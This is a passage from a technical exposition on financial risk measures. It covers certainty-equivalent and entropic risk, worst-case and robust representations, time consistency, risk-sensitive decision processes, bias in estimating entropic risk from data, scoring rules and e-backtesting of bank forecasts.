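and Y reaches it when 1 − Y is proportional to D. Drapeau, Kupper and Reda (2010), in *A Note on Robust Representations of Law-Invariant Quasiconvex Functions*, obtain this formula along with similar ones for logarithmic and power utility.

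We can check it on a fair coin toss that pays 0 or −2, whose quadratic risk is √5 − 1 ≈ 1.236. The values of 1 − X are 1 and 3, so the worst model gives the loss a probability of ¾. Under this model the expected loss is 1.5 and E[D²] is 1.25, so R = 2.5/√1.25 − 1, which is again 1.236.

For logarithmic utility and positive outcomes, the penalty for changing the model multiplies the expected payoff. The certainty equivalent is the smallest value over all models of

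E_Q[X] · exp(H(P, Q)),

where the two models have changed places in the relative entropy. For the toss between 100 and 200, the worst model weights the outcomes by 1/X, giving 100 a probability of ⅔. The expected payoff is then 133.3, the factor is 1.061, and the product is 141.4, the geometric mean.

| Transform | Worst model weights each state by | R(t, Q) |
|---|---|---|
| exp(−γx) | exp(−γX) | t − H(Q, P)/γ |
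| (1 − x)², outcomes of at most 1 | 1 − X | (1 + t)/√E[D²] − 1 |
| −ln x, positive outcomes | 1/X | t · exp(H(P, Q)) |

The last column also shows how each measure responds to cash. Raising t, the expected loss under Q, by 1 raises R by exactly 1 for the exponential, by at most 1 for the quadratic and by at least 1 for the logarithm. Under cash subadditivity, R never changes by more than t does, a fact that Centrone and colleagues use. The quadratic measure is cash-subadditive, but the logarithmic one is not.

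For other convex transforms, a formula from Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues reduces the search over positions to a search over one number. With ℓ(x) = f(−x), it reads

R(t, Q) = ℓ⁻¹( max over k ≥ 0 of { kt − E[ℓ*(kD)] } ),

where ℓ*(y) is the largest value of yx − ℓ(x) over all x. This definition gives kD·(−Y) ≤ ℓ(−Y) + ℓ*(kD) in every state. Taking expectations for a position with E_Q[−Y] = t shows that kt − E[ℓ*(kD)] never exceeds the average penalty of Y. The best k gives the highest of these lower bounds. For the exponential, the maximum is exp(γt − H(Q, P)), and applying ℓ⁻¹ gives t − H(Q, P)/γ again.

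Because certainty equivalents are law-invariant, R depends on Q only through the distribution of its density, not on which states have high density. The worst arrangement puts the highest densities on the largest losses, so Drapeau and colleagues replace the models with increasing weights on losses ranked from smallest to largest.

### Test functions for lotteries

On distributions, P and Q are again lotteries, and no states remain for a model to reweight. Frittelli and colleagues use test functions instead. A test function h is continuous, bounded and decreasing (possibly with flat stretches), so it acts as a penalty. They prove that every risk measure that is monotone, quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous on lotteries satisfies

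Φ(P) = sup over h of R(∫ h dP, h), where R(t, h) = inf { Φ(Q) : ∫ h dQ ≥ t }.

R is the lowest risk among lotteries with an average penalty of at least t. In *Risk Preferences*, Drapeau (2010) calls the version with probability models "model risk" and the version with test functions "distributional risk".

The proof separates P from safer lotteries. P satisfies its own constraint, so R(∫ h dP, h) is at most Φ(P) for every h. For a small ε > 0, the lotteries with risk at most Φ(P) − ε form a closed convex set that doesn't contain P. By the Hahn–Banach theorem, some continuous, bounded h has a higher average under P than under any lottery in the set. Every lottery that matches P's average of h therefore lies outside the set and has risk above Φ(P) − ε.

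This h need not be decreasing, so Frittelli and colleagues replace h(x) with the highest value of h at x or any better outcome. The average under P can't fall. For a lottery in the safe set, the new average is the limit of the old h's averages over improved versions of that lottery. These versions are also in the set, so the average under P is still higher.

For a certainty-equivalent measure with a bounded transform f, f itself attains the supremum. Because −f⁻¹ is increasing, any Q with ∫ f dQ ≥ ∫ f dP satisfies Φ_f(Q) ≥ Φ_f(P). P also meets this constraint, so the infimum over all such Q is Φ_f(P). The logistic measure has a bounded f, so it has a worst-case form on lotteries, although it has none on positions.

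An unbounded f, such as the exponential, isn't a permitted test function, so we cap it. Let h_K(x) = min(f(x), K), and let a_K be the average of h_K under P. If a lottery's average capped penalty is at least a_K, so is its average uncapped penalty, and its risk is therefore at least −f⁻¹(a_K). A sure outcome with penalty a_K attains this bound. As K grows, a_K rises to ∫ f dP, so the bound rises to Φ_f(P).

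If the losses are bounded, the cap has no effect once K reaches the penalty for the largest loss. For the even bet of 1 with γ = 1, this happens at K = e ≈ 2.718, whereas K = 2 gives 0.169 instead of 0.434. In the game that costs 1 for every toss until the first heads, the exponential risk is infinite. Caps of e¹⁰, e²⁰ and e¹⁰⁰ give 4.60, 7.70 and 32.25, and the values grow without limit as K increases.

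The formula says little new about a certainty equivalent, since the best test function is f or a capped version of it. It says more about measures without a fixed transform. For the worst-case measure, R(t, h) = −h⁻¹(t), so the largest possible loss is the supremum of the certainty-equivalent risks over all bounded transforms. For Value at Risk at 5 per cent, a lottery with risk at most m can have at most a 5 per cent chance of losing more than m. Its average penalty is then at most

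0.05h(−∞) + 0.95h(−m),

where h(−∞) is the upper limit of h. Setting this equal to t and solving for m gives R(t, h). The test functions that approach the supremum drop steeply near the lottery's own Value at Risk, so they change from lottery to lottery.

Frittelli and colleagues also restate the test functions as distribution functions. After rescaling, h falls from 1 to 0, so h(x) is the probability that a random benchmark exceeds x. If the benchmark is independent of the lottery, the average penalty is the probability that the lottery falls short of it. The logistic penalty corresponds to a benchmark with a logistic distribution, and a fair toss between 1 and −1 falls short of that benchmark half the time.

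### Perturbed positions

Changing the probabilities leaves the payoff in each state untouched, although a bank may have misjudged the payoffs too. In a paper from March 2026, Centrone and colleagues assign to each position X a set S(X) of perturbed versions and define the robust risk as the highest risk in the set:

sup over Z in S(X) of ρ_f(Z).

They assume that f is convex and that every perturbed version of λX + (1−λ)Y is a weighted average, with the same weights, of perturbed versions of X and Y. The robust measure is then quasi-convex and equals

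sup over Q of R(φ_Q(X), Q), where φ_Q(X) = sup over Z in S(X) of E_Q[−Z].

The derivation swaps the order of the suprema over positions and models. Since R is increasing and continuous in the expected loss, only the highest expected loss under each model matters. The perturbations therefore change the first argument of R but not the function itself.

If every payoff may be wrong by up to ε, the highest expected loss is E_Q[−X] + ε, and the robust risk is ρ_f(X − ε). Under the entropic measure, the possible error adds ε to the risk. For the toss between 0 and −2, an error of 0.1 raises the quadratic risk by only 0.090.

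Limiting the average error instead of the largest one can have drastic effects. Suppose the root-mean-square error, √E[(Z − X)²], may be at most ε. Then

φ_Q(X) = E_Q[−X] + ε√E[D²],

and substituting this into the quadratic R raises the risk by exactly ε for every position. The entropic risk becomes infinite, however small ε is. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 1, a sure 0 may turn into a loss of 10 with probability 0.01 per cent, which has an entropic risk of 1.16. It may also turn into a loss of 20 with probability 0.0025 per cent, which has a risk of 9.40, and larger, rarer losses raise the risk without limit. An entropic measure therefore needs a limit on the largest error, or at least on the tail of the errors.

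Centrone and colleagues also state a bound for law-invariant, quasi-convex and cash-subadditive measures when the perturbed distribution lies within a distance ε of the original. For errors measured by root mean square, the bound is ρ(X) + ε√E[D²], where D is the density of the worst model for the unperturbed position. This bound can fail because a perturbation can change the worst model.

For example, let the risk be the larger of the expected loss and 1 less than the average loss over the worst half of the probability. For a sure 0, the only worst model is P, so the bound with ε = 10 is 10. An even chance of losing 14 or nothing is within 10 of the sure 0, since its root mean square is 9.9, but its risk is 13.

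The paper also obtains quasi-convexity from a condition on the perturbation sets. If every perturbed version of an average of X and Y is also a perturbed version of X or of Y, the robust measure is quasi-convex even when the original measure isn't. One family of sets with this property assigns to X all positions whose risk under a second, quasi-convex and cash-subadditive measure exceeds that of X by at most ε. The robust risk then depends on X only through the second measure. Applying this to the logistic measure would remove its penalty for hedging but also discard the logistic ranking of positions.

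## Risk over several stages

A bank that holds a position for several months reassesses it whenever news arrives. The certainty equivalent at date t uses the probabilities that remain after the news up to t:

C_t(X) = f⁻¹(E[f(X) | news up to t]) and ρ_t(X) = −C_t(X).

This is the conditional certainty equivalent. At t = 0 no news has arrived, so C₀(X) is the ordinary certainty equivalent. Tomorrow's value C₁(X) depends on the news, so today it is itself an uncertain position.

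A family of such measures is time-consistent if, whenever one position will be at least as risky as another tomorrow whatever the news, it is also at least as risky today. If a bank's measures lack this property, the bank may choose X over Y today even though it knows it will prefer Y tomorrow.

For calculations, a second form of the condition is more convenient:

ρ₀(X) = ρ₀(C₁(X)).

Once the news is out, C₁(X) is a sure amount with the same risk as X, so time consistency requires them to have the same risk today. Conversely, if X is at least as risky as Y after any news, then C₁(X) ≤ C₁(Y) in every state. Monotonicity and the second form then imply that X is at least as risky as Y today.

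### A fixed transform passes the test

Applying f to tomorrow's certainty equivalent undoes the inverse and leaves the conditional average penalty, f(C₁(X)) = E[f(X) | news]. The average of this over all possible news is E[f(X)]. Hence

C₀(C₁(X)) = f⁻¹(E[f(C₁(X))]) = f⁻¹(E[f(X)]) = C₀(X).

The proof needs neither convexity nor cash additivity, so even the logistic measure is time-consistent.

Suppose someone holds two independent bets of 1, one settled tomorrow and the other the day after, and measures risk using the exponential transform with γ = 1. After the first toss, the holder has won or lost 1 and still faces a bet with risk 0.434, so the certainty equivalent is 0.566 or −1.434. A fair toss between these two amounts has an average penalty of ½(e^−0.566 + e^1.434) ≈ 2.381 and a risk of 0.868. Evaluating the sum of the two bets directly also gives 0.868, twice the risk of one bet.

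The worst-case form gives the same answer because the relative entropy of a two-stage model is that of its first stage plus the expected relative entropy of its second. In the example's worst model, each coin loses with probability 0.881 and adds 0.328 to the relative entropy. The expected loss of 1.523 minus the total relative entropy of 0.656 is again about 0.868. Lacker's *Law Invariant Risk Measures and Information Divergences* (2015) connects such chain rules, for relative entropy and other divergences, with weaker kinds of time consistency.

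### Average Value at Risk on a two-stage tree

Average Value at Risk, also called expected shortfall, fails the test. Suppose good and bad news are equally likely tomorrow. X loses 10 or nothing with equal chance after bad news and pays 0 after good news. Y loses 8 after bad news and gains 1 after good news. The table uses the 50 per cent level, so the measure is the average loss over the worst half of the probability.

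| | Average Value at Risk of X | Average Value at Risk of Y | Entropic risk of X, γ = 1 | Entropic risk of Y, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow, after bad news | 10 | 8 | 9.307 | 8 |
| Tomorrow, after good news | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Today | 5 | 8 | 8.614 | 7.307 |

Under Average Value at Risk, X is riskier tomorrow whatever happens, yet safer today. Today's calculation averages over the worst half of outcomes by probability, which includes everything that can follow bad news, even the even chance that X loses nothing. After bad news, tomorrow's calculation averages over only the worse half of the remaining outcomes, which excludes those where X loses nothing.

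One repair is to apply the measure stage by stage. Tomorrow the risk of X will be either 10 or 0, with equal probability. The average over the worst half of these outcomes is 10, so X has a risk of 10 today, while Y has a risk of 8. The ranking is now consistent, but the measure depends on when information arrives. If the bank learned the whole outcome of X tomorrow, there would be only one uncertain stage and the risk today would be 5, even though in both cases X loses 10 with probability ¼ and 0 otherwise.

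Beiglböck and colleagues defend this dependence, arguing that two positions should count as the same only if they have the same distribution and information about them arrives in the same way over time. They call this condition adapted law invariance. They prove that, under a continuity condition and a mild requirement on possible losses, the time-consistent and cash-additive measures with this property are exactly those that apply an ordinary law-invariant measure at each stage. The measure may differ between stages. Supervisors therefore have far more choice than under ordinary law invariance, but two banks with the same distribution of final losses may need different amounts of capital.

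### The Kupper–Schachermayer theorem

If the risk today may depend only on the final distribution, Kupper and Schachermayer show that little besides the certainty equivalent remains. Their model has infinitely many dates, each of which brings a new random number, uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the past. The positions are bounded and take values in an open interval (a, b), which may be the whole line. A function c₀ on these positions must satisfy six conditions:

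- A sure amount is worth itself.
- A position that never pays less than another, and sometimes pays more, is worth strictly more.
- A small enough change in all payoffs changes the value only slightly.
- Positions with the same distribution have the same value.
- For every date t there is a conditional value c_t with c₀(X) = c₀(c_t(X)). It must be local, so that after any news it depends only on the payoffs still possible.
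- For every amount x and every stake ε that keeps the outcomes inside the interval, some bet that wins ε with positive probability and otherwise loses ε makes the holder of x worse off.

By the theorem, these conditions hold exactly when c₀(X) = u⁻¹(E[u(X)]) for some continuous, strictly increasing u. The conditional values must then use the same u.

Locality excludes the escape from Allais's example in which people let their choice depend on prizes they can no longer win.

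A second theorem adds cash additivity, including for amounts that become known only at date t. It replaces strict monotonicity and the continuity conditions with relevance, which requires a positive risk for any position that loses a fixed amount with positive probability and otherwise pays nothing. The only law-invariant, time-consistent measures are then

ρ_t(X) = (1/γ) ln E[exp(−γX) | news up to t],

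with γ anywhere above −∞, together with the limits at γ = 0, which is expected loss, and γ = ∞, which is the worst case. Only the two limits are coherent. Average Value at Risk is relevant, law-invariant and cash-additive, so the theorem already implies that some tree like the one above must exist.

In the original proof, Kupper and Schachermayer build a random walk from small bets. Each step wins or loses ε, plus just enough cash to make the step's risk zero. By time consistency, the risk of the walk at any bounded stopping time is minus its starting value. For some γ, the entropic risk of each step is also zero, so the entropic measure gives the stopped walk the same risk. Kupper and Schachermayer approximate the distribution of any bounded position by stopping suitable walks, so the two measures must agree on that position.

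In July 2026 Beiglböck and colleagues published a shorter proof of the second theorem that needs only two periods and leads directly to the replacement axiom. Its first step shows that irrelevant news can't change a risk. Suppose tomorrow's news is independent of a lottery's payoff, but the lottery is riskier after news A than after equally likely news B. Holding the lottery only after A and holding it only after B give the same distribution of payoffs. But after a suitable sure amount is subtracted from the lottery in both cases, time consistency and relevance would give the two positions different risks today, which contradicts law invariance.

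The second step lets tomorrow's news select one of several lotteries P₁, …, Pₙ, with probabilities q₁, …, qₙ. By the first step, once the news has selected Pᵢ, its certainty equivalent is c(Pᵢ), the same as today. Time consistency then gives

c(q₁P₁ + … + qₙPₙ) = c(the lottery that pays c(Pᵢ) with probability qᵢ).

Each lottery in the mixture can therefore be replaced by its certainty equivalent, which is the replacement property. The de Finetti–Kolmogorov–Nagumo theorem then gives the transform, and the cash-additivity equation implies that it is linear or exponential. The worst-case measure needs separate treatment because it isn't strictly monotone.

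The argument for the entropic measure is only as strong as the requirement that measured risk not depend on when information arrives. That requirement is reasonable for a supervisor who wants one capital figure per distribution, but less convincing for a bank that can still sell or hedge after early news.

A supervisor may also accept a condition weaker than full time consistency, one that concerns only acceptability. A position that will be acceptable tomorrow whatever the news must be acceptable today, and likewise for unacceptable positions. Kupper and Schachermayer cite Weber's result that, for law-invariant convex measures, this condition leads to shortfall risk. Shortfall risk meets the condition because today's average penalty is the average of tomorrow's possible average penalties, so if none of those exceeds the limit, today's doesn't either. But unless the penalty is exponential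 or linear, shortfall risk reverses the ranking of some pair of positions between today and tomorrow.

### When the transform changes with the date

Suppose a firm uses γ = 1 today and γ = 2 tomorrow. It can hold an even bet of 1, settled the day after tomorrow, or accept a sure loss of 0.5. Today the bet has a risk of 0.434, so the firm takes it. Tomorrow, with no new information, the risk will be 0.6625, and the firm would rather lose 0.5. More generally, Kupper and Schachermayer's uniqueness result shows that today's measure is consistent with only one measure tomorrow, so f can change only by adding a constant or rescaling.

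Stage-by-stage evaluation again restores consistency by giving up law invariance. The firm then uses γ = 1 for what it learns tomorrow and γ = 2 for what it learns the day after. The same bet therefore has a risk today of 0.434 if it is settled tomorrow and 0.6625 if it is settled a day later.

Discounting can change the transform without anybody intending it. If β is the discount factor for one period, the scaling rule for the entropic measure gives

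ρ_γ(βX) = βρ_{γβ}(X).

The firm's effective risk aversion for a payment t periods away is γβᵗ, measured in the money of the payment date. With γ = 1 and β = 0.95 a year, this is about 0.599 for payments in ten years. A bet of 1 at that date is as bad as a sure loss of 0.283 at the same date, compared with 0.434 for an immediate bet.

This is consistent as long as the firm keeps measuring everything in today's money. It becomes inconsistent if the firm resets γ to 1 each year in that year's money. If the firm can choose between the bet and a sure loss of 0.35, both ten years away, it prefers the bet now but switches to the sure loss when the time comes.

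Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control*, show how the falling risk aversion affects a long series of decisions. In their example, a player enters a new lottery every second period, with a prize of 7 paid one period later. The player can pay 1 for an 80 per cent chance of the prize, pay nothing for a 50 per cent chance, or receive 1 and have a 20 per cent chance. The discount factor is 0.95 per period and the risk aversion is 1.

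The best plan is to take the sure 1 in the first four rounds and pay for the 80 per cent chance from the fifth round on. Its certainty equivalent is about 22.8, compared with 21.4 for always paying and 15.6 for always taking the sure 1. A player who made a new plan in every round, each time with a risk aversion of 1, would keep postponing the switch and so always take the sure 1.

Bäuerle and colleagues prove that when the numbers of states and actions are finite, some optimal plan uses a fixed rule after finitely many periods. If γ is close enough to zero, one fixed rule is optimal from the start. This rule has the lowest variance among those with the highest expected reward, and higher moments break any remaining ties. A very small γ can therefore be useful even to someone who cares mainly about the mean.

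Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, distinguish applying a criterion to the total discounted reward, as in this example, from applying it recursively at each stage. For the entropic measure, the two approaches agree without discounting but differ with it, because the recursive approach uses the full γ at every stage. Under the recursive approach, the sure 1 is optimal in every round of the lottery example. The recursive risk also depends on when the uncertainty is resolved. For a bet of 1 paid in ten years, it is 0.260 if the coin lands in year ten, but 0.177 if it lands in year one.

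### Stopping and control

Multistage problems are usually solved backwards, by finding the best decision at the last date, then at the date before, and so on. This method needs a state, a summary of the past that contains everything relevant to the next decision. Money already earned or spent is irrelevant to someone who maximizes expected profit, but it matters under a general f because risk aversion can change with wealth.

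Bäuerle and Rieder therefore add the running total s of past gains and costs to the state in their stopping problems. Let a house seller have an offer x, a running total s, and n further offers to come, each after a maintenance cost k. The lowest attainable average penalty satisfies

V₀(x, s) = f(x + s), and Vₙ(x, s) = min{ f(x + s), E[Vₙ₋₁(x′, s − k)] },

where x′ is the next offer. The seller accepts when the first term in the braces is no larger than the second.

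Suppose a seller will receive one more offer, 100 or 200 with equal chance, at a further cost of 10. Let s be the running total, including the seller's initial wealth. For the exponential, f(x + s) = exp(−γs)f(x). The factor exp(−γs) multiplies both terms being compared, so it doesn't affect which is smaller, and the decision doesn't depend on s.

| Running total s | Lowest acceptable offer, square-root utility | Lowest acceptable offer, exponential with γ = 0.01 |
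|---|---|---|
| 0 | 135.4 | 128.0 |
| −80 | 126.6 | 128.0 |

The seller with square-root utility who has already spent 80 will accept a lower offer, because the next one could leave the seller with very little. If the seller doesn't know the distribution of offers, the state must also include the seller's current beliefs about it, even with exponential utility.

The same method works when decisions affect what happens next. Bäuerle and Rieder minimize the certainty equivalent of total cost in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. A general transform again requires the accumulated cost as an extra state variable and, with discounting, the current discount factor as well. The exponential transform doesn't require the accumulated cost, but with discounting it still requires the discount factor because the effective risk aversion depends on it. Power and logarithmic transforms require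 only one extra variable, the accumulated cost divided by the discount factor.

The drawback of this saving is that the optimal decision can ignore current wealth. In Bäuerle and Rieder's casino example, a gambler bets repeatedly at even money and wins each game with probability p > ½. With logarithmic utility, the optimal bet is the fraction 2p − 1 of current wealth. With exponential utility, it is the fixed amount ln(p/(1−p))/(2γ), if the gambler may borrow. For p = 0.6 and γ = 0.01, the exponential bet is about 20 whether the gambler has 100 or 100,000, while the logarithmic bet rises from 20 to 20,000.

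The transforms differ more over long horizons. Suppose each period costs 0 or 2 with equal chance, independently of the others. Under a quadratic penalty on total cost, the certainty equivalent per period is √(1 + 1/n) after n periods, which falls from 1.414 for one period to 1.005 for 100 and approaches the mean of 1. Under the exponential with γ = 1, it stays at 1.434 because the entropic risks of independent costs add up. Bäuerle and Rieder prove that, for power penalties with an exponent of at least 1 and systems that keep returning to the same states, the lowest long-run average cost equals that of a risk-neutral decision maker. A decision maker who uses the exponential can keep accepting a higher average cost to reduce risk, however long the horizon.

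## Estimating and checking the measure from data

The calculations so far took the probabilities as known. A bank usually has only a record of past profits x₁, …, x_N. The simplest estimate treats each of them as equally likely:

ρ̂ = −f⁻¹((f(x₁) + … + f(x_N))/N).

The plug-in estimator of the entropic risk measure replaces the true probabilities with observed frequencies. It equals (1/γ) ln Â, where Â is the sample average of exp(−γxᵢ). If the observations are independent and the true average penalty A = E[exp(−γX)] is finite, Â converges to A as the sample grows, so the estimate converges to the true risk.

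In a finite sample, however, the entropic estimate is too low on average. The logarithm is strictly concave and E[Â] = A, so Jensen's inequality gives

E[ρ̂] = (1/γ)E[ln Â] < (1/γ) ln A = ρ_γ(X),

unless X is a sure amount. With a single observation, the estimate is just the observed loss, whose average is the expected loss. For an even bet of 1 with γ = 1, the estimate therefore averages 0 instead of 0.434. With two observations, it is −1 or 1 with probability ¼ each and 0.434 otherwise, so it averages 0.217. The same argument applies to every strictly convex f, because −f⁻¹ is then concave. Only for the plain mean is the estimate right on average whatever the distribution.

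### How large the bias is

The delta method approximates the bias with a Taylor expansion. Near A,

ln Â ≈ ln A + (Â − A)/A − (Â − A)²/(2A²).

The middle term averages to zero. The variance of Â is the variance of a single penalty divided by N, so with v = Var(exp(−γX))/A²,

E[ρ̂] ≈ ρ_γ(X) − v/(2γN).

The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N. For a normal profit with variance σ², v = exp(γ²σ²) − 1, so the bias is about γσ²/(2N) for small γ but grows very rapidly for large γ.

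*Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* illustrates the problem using an insurer whose losses follow a gamma distribution with shape 10, scale 0.24 and mean 2.4. The insurer's lowest acceptable premium is the entropic risk of the loss. In the paper's simulations, with 10,000 samples of each size from 50 to 500, the more risk-averse insurers underestimated the premium substantially, even with 500 observations. The table applies the delta method to the same losses.

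| γ | True risk | v | Approximate bias, N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.557 | 0.21 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 2.744 | 1.86 | 0.002 |
| 1.5 | 2.975 | 43.9 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 3.270 | 199 million | 99,600 |

The last figure is too large, because the estimate is never below the average loss in the sample and so the bias can't exceed 3.270 − 2.4 = 0.870. The approximation is accurate only when v/N is small, and the bias is then only ½√(v/N) times the standard error of the estimate, so the formula gives little help when the bias is large enough to matter.

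At γ = 2, the worst 0.2 per cent of losses contribute about 32 per cent of the average penalty. A sample of 500 contains one such loss on average, and more than a third of samples of that size contain none.

The problem is clearer with a rarer loss. The earlier position that loses 100 with probability 0.1 per cent has a risk of 31.4 at γ = 0.1.

| Losses among 500 observations | Probability | Estimated risk |
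|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.6% | 0 |
| 1 | 30.3% | 38.1 |
| 2 | 7.6% | 44.9 |
| 3 or more | 1.4% | 48.9 or more |

The estimate averages 15.7, half the true value of 31.4, and no sample gives an estimate close to the true value. The delta method approximates the bias as 9.1, but the actual bias is 15.7. With 10,000 observations, the loss is almost certain to appear in the sample, and the delta method's approximation of the bias falls to 0.46.

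### Correcting the bias

The paper on optimistic bias proposes a correction based on simulation. The method fits a distribution to the data, draws many samples of size N from it, and computes the plug-in estimate for each sample. The true risk under the fitted distribution is known, so the method can calculate how far each estimate falls short of it. It then adds the median shortfall to the original estimate, aiming for a result that is too high about as often as it is too low.

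The paper's theory assumes that E[exp(t|X|)] is finite for some t greater than 2γ. This condition is stricter than requiring a finite risk and ensures that the penalty has a finite variance. For the gamma losses above, the risk is finite for γ below 4.17, but the assumption holds only for γ below 2.08. If the fitted distributions satisfy a uniform version of the assumption, the corrected estimate converges to the true risk with probability one. The plug-in estimate also converges to it, so this result doesn't show that the correction helps in a finite sample.

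Much depends on how the distribution is fitted. The paper uses mixtures of normal distributions, whose entropic risk has an explicit formula. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit them, mainly matches the bulk of the data, and the resulting correction was too small in the paper's simulations. The paper therefore offers two alternatives:

- Risk matching splits the data into groups and computes the entropic risk of each. It then adjusts the mixture until simulated groups show a similar spread of risks.
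- Tail matching records the largest loss in each group and finds a normal distribution whose largest losses behave similarly. This distribution gets half the weight in the mixture. A single point gets the other half and keeps the overall mean equal to that of the data.

In a test, as the sample size grew from 1,000 to 500,000 observations, the correction from risk matching shrank at about the same rate as the true bias. The correction from tail matching shrank more slowly, so it tended to overstate the risk.

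Another experiment compared these methods with six others on three projects, whose losses were 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 times the same random variable. It used γ = 3 and 1,000 samples of 10,000 observations each. The six methods were the plug-in estimate, the ordinary bootstrap (which resamples the observed data), a maximum-likelihood mixture, the median of estimates from separate blocks, leave-one-out cross-validation and the optimizer's information criterion. All six tended to underestimate the risk of the two larger projects, and most ranked the largest project best. With either of the new corrections, the smallest project ranked best.

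The information criterion adds v̂/(γN) to the plug-in estimate, where v̂ is the sample version of v. This is twice the delta-method bias, because the criterion estimates the cost on new data of the advance payment chosen from the sample in the optimized certainty equivalent. That payment's cost in the sample is about v/(2γN) below the true cost of the best payment, and its cost on new data is about v/(2γN) above that true cost. The criterion corrects for both gaps.

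Leave-one-out cross-validation chooses the payment from all observations but one, evaluates it on the one left out, and averages the results. This overestimates the risk on average, yet in the project experiment it came out below the true value in more than 75 per cent of samples. Both can happen because, with the rare loss of 100, for example, the method gives 0 if the loss is missing from the 500 observations and about 469 if it occurs once. When estimates are this skewed, being right on average is a poor goal, which is a good reason to aim for the median instead. However, no correction based only on the data can help when all 500 observations are zero.

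### The insurance experiment

The paper also applies its correction to a choice of insurance policies. An insurer with risk aversion γ = 2 offers each of five households a share of coverage at a premium. The households have risk aversions from 2.1 to 2.9, and each accepts if the policy doesn't raise its estimated risk. To guard against sampling error, the insurer assumes that the observed losses may all be wrong by up to a distance ε. A larger ε makes coverage look more expensive, so the insurer offers less of it.

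The insurer chooses ε by fivefold cross-validation, which sets policies using four-fifths of the data and measures their risk on the rest. That measurement is again a plug-in estimate and therefore too low, especially for the riskier policies that a small ε produces. In 100 simulated data sets, ordinary cross-validation typically chose too small an ε. With either correction, the insurer's risk on a million new draws was lower, and close to what it would have been if the insurer had used those draws to choose ε. When the households' losses were only weakly correlated, both corrections overstated the insurer's risk.

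These results fall outside the paper's own moment assumption. The household losses have a gamma distribution with scale 0.45, so their entropic risk is finite only for γ below about 2.22. Four of the five households have a larger γ, so their risk without insurance is infinite. Their estimates are finite only because every sample is finite. The paper attributes the rise in premiums with sample size to more accurate estimates, but the estimates for these four households have no finite value to approach. The insurer's penalty also has infinite variance if it covers more than 56 per cent of any household's loss. The experiment is better evidence that the correction improves the choice of policy than that it measures the risk accurately.

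### Scoring forecasts

A supervisor who receives risk forecasts from several banks or models needs a way to compare them with the profits that follow. A scoring rule S(r, x) assigns a penalty to the forecast r when the profit is x. A risk measure is elicitable if the expected value of some scoring rule is lowest only at the true risk. Forecasters who want a low average score then have an incentive to report their best estimate of the risk.

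For certainty-equivalent measures, a suitable rule is (f(x) − f(−r))². Its expected value is

E[(f(X) − f(−r))²] = Var(f(X)) + (E[f(X)] − f(−r))².

The forecast affects only the last term, which is zero exactly when f(−r) = E[f(X)], or r = ρ_f(X). This argument requires E[f(X)²] to be finite. For the entropic measure, that means E[exp(−2γX)] must be finite, which is again a stricter condition than finite risk.

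A different score avoids the extra condition. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* shows that, for any strictly convex and differentiable function φ, the score −φ(a) − φ′(a)(y − a) elicits the mean of y and requires only that this mean exist. Setting a = exp(γr), y = exp(−γx) and φ(a) = −ln a, and dividing by γ, gives

S(r, x) = r + (exp(−γ(x + r)) − 1)/γ.

This is the expression inside the minimum formula for the entropic measure. The lowest expected score is therefore the risk itself.

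Both scores rank the same forecast best but may rank wrong forecasts differently. For example, an even bet of 1 with γ = 1 has a risk of 0.434.

| Forecast | Expected squared score | Expected exponential score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.676 | 0.543 |
| 0.434 | 1.381 | 0.434 |
| 0.8 | 1.847 | 0.493 |

A supervisor comparing the forecasts 0 and 0.8 would prefer the first under the squared score and the second under the exponential score. The supervisor should therefore choose the score before seeing the results. Scoring also doesn't solve the problem of losses missing from the sample. When the rare loss of 100 is absent, as it is in 61 per cent of samples of 500, a forecast of 0 scores better than the correct forecast of 31.4.

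If a risk measure is elicitable and two distributions have the same risk r, any mixture of them also has risk r. The forecast r minimizes the expected score under each distribution, and the expected score under the mixture is a weighted average of the two, so r minimizes that as well. Certainty-equivalent measures have this property because they satisfy betweenness. Average Value at Risk does not, since the earlier example mixed two lotteries with risk 0 and obtained a risk of ¼. No scoring rule can therefore elicit Average Value at Risk alone, although Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel showed that a rule exists for forecasts of it and Value at Risk together.

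### Backtesting

Scores rank forecasts against each other, whereas a backtest asks whether one bank's forecasts have been too low. In September 2026, Oestmann and Dickhaus extended a method called e-backtesting, which Qiuqi Wang, Ruodu Wang and Ziegel had developed for Value at Risk and Average Value at Risk. It needs a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the forecast is high enough and above 1 if the forecast is too low. The extension gives a general way to build such statistics for risk measures that are the minimum of an expected cost. Applied to the minimum formula for the entropic measure, it yields

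e(x, r) = exp(−γ(x + r)).

The statistic e(X, r) = exp(−γ(X + r)) has expectation exp(γ(ρ_γ(X) − r)), which exceeds 1 exactly when r is below the true risk. For any transform f with greatest lower bound b, the ratio (f(X) − b)/(f(−r) − b) works the same way.

The test treats each day as a bet against the bank's forecast. It starts with a wealth of M = 1 and stakes a fraction λ of the current wealth each day, changing it to

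M · (1 − λ + λe(x, r)).

The fraction must be chosen before the day's profit is known. If every forecast is at least as high as the risk given past information, the wealth can't be expected to grow, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. The supervisor can check the wealth every day and stop at any time. The daily profits need not be independent or follow the same distribution.

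Suppose a bank holds a new even bet of 1 every day and forecasts a risk of 0.3 instead of 0.434. The statistic is 2.014 after a loss and 0.273 after a win. The best stake is about 19 per cent, which multiplies the wealth by 1.197 after a loss and by 0.859 after a win. The logarithm of the wealth rises by 0.0137 a day on average, and at that rate the wealth takes about 219 days to reach 20. A supervisor who doesn't know the true probabilities has to learn the stake from past data and will usually need longer.

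Oestmann and Dickhaus simulated sample sizes for Average Value at Risk, where the bank must also forecast Value at Risk. They recommend a lower threshold of 3.5 for an approximate 5 per cent test. With correct forecasts of normal losses, the wealth passed 3.5 within 1,000 days in 3.7 per cent of runs, but Ville's inequality doesn't guarantee such a low rate in general. The next table gives the number of days needed at this threshold for an 80 per cent chance of detecting forecasts that are too low. Both risk measures are at the level of the worst 1 per cent, and both forecasts are too low by the same factor.

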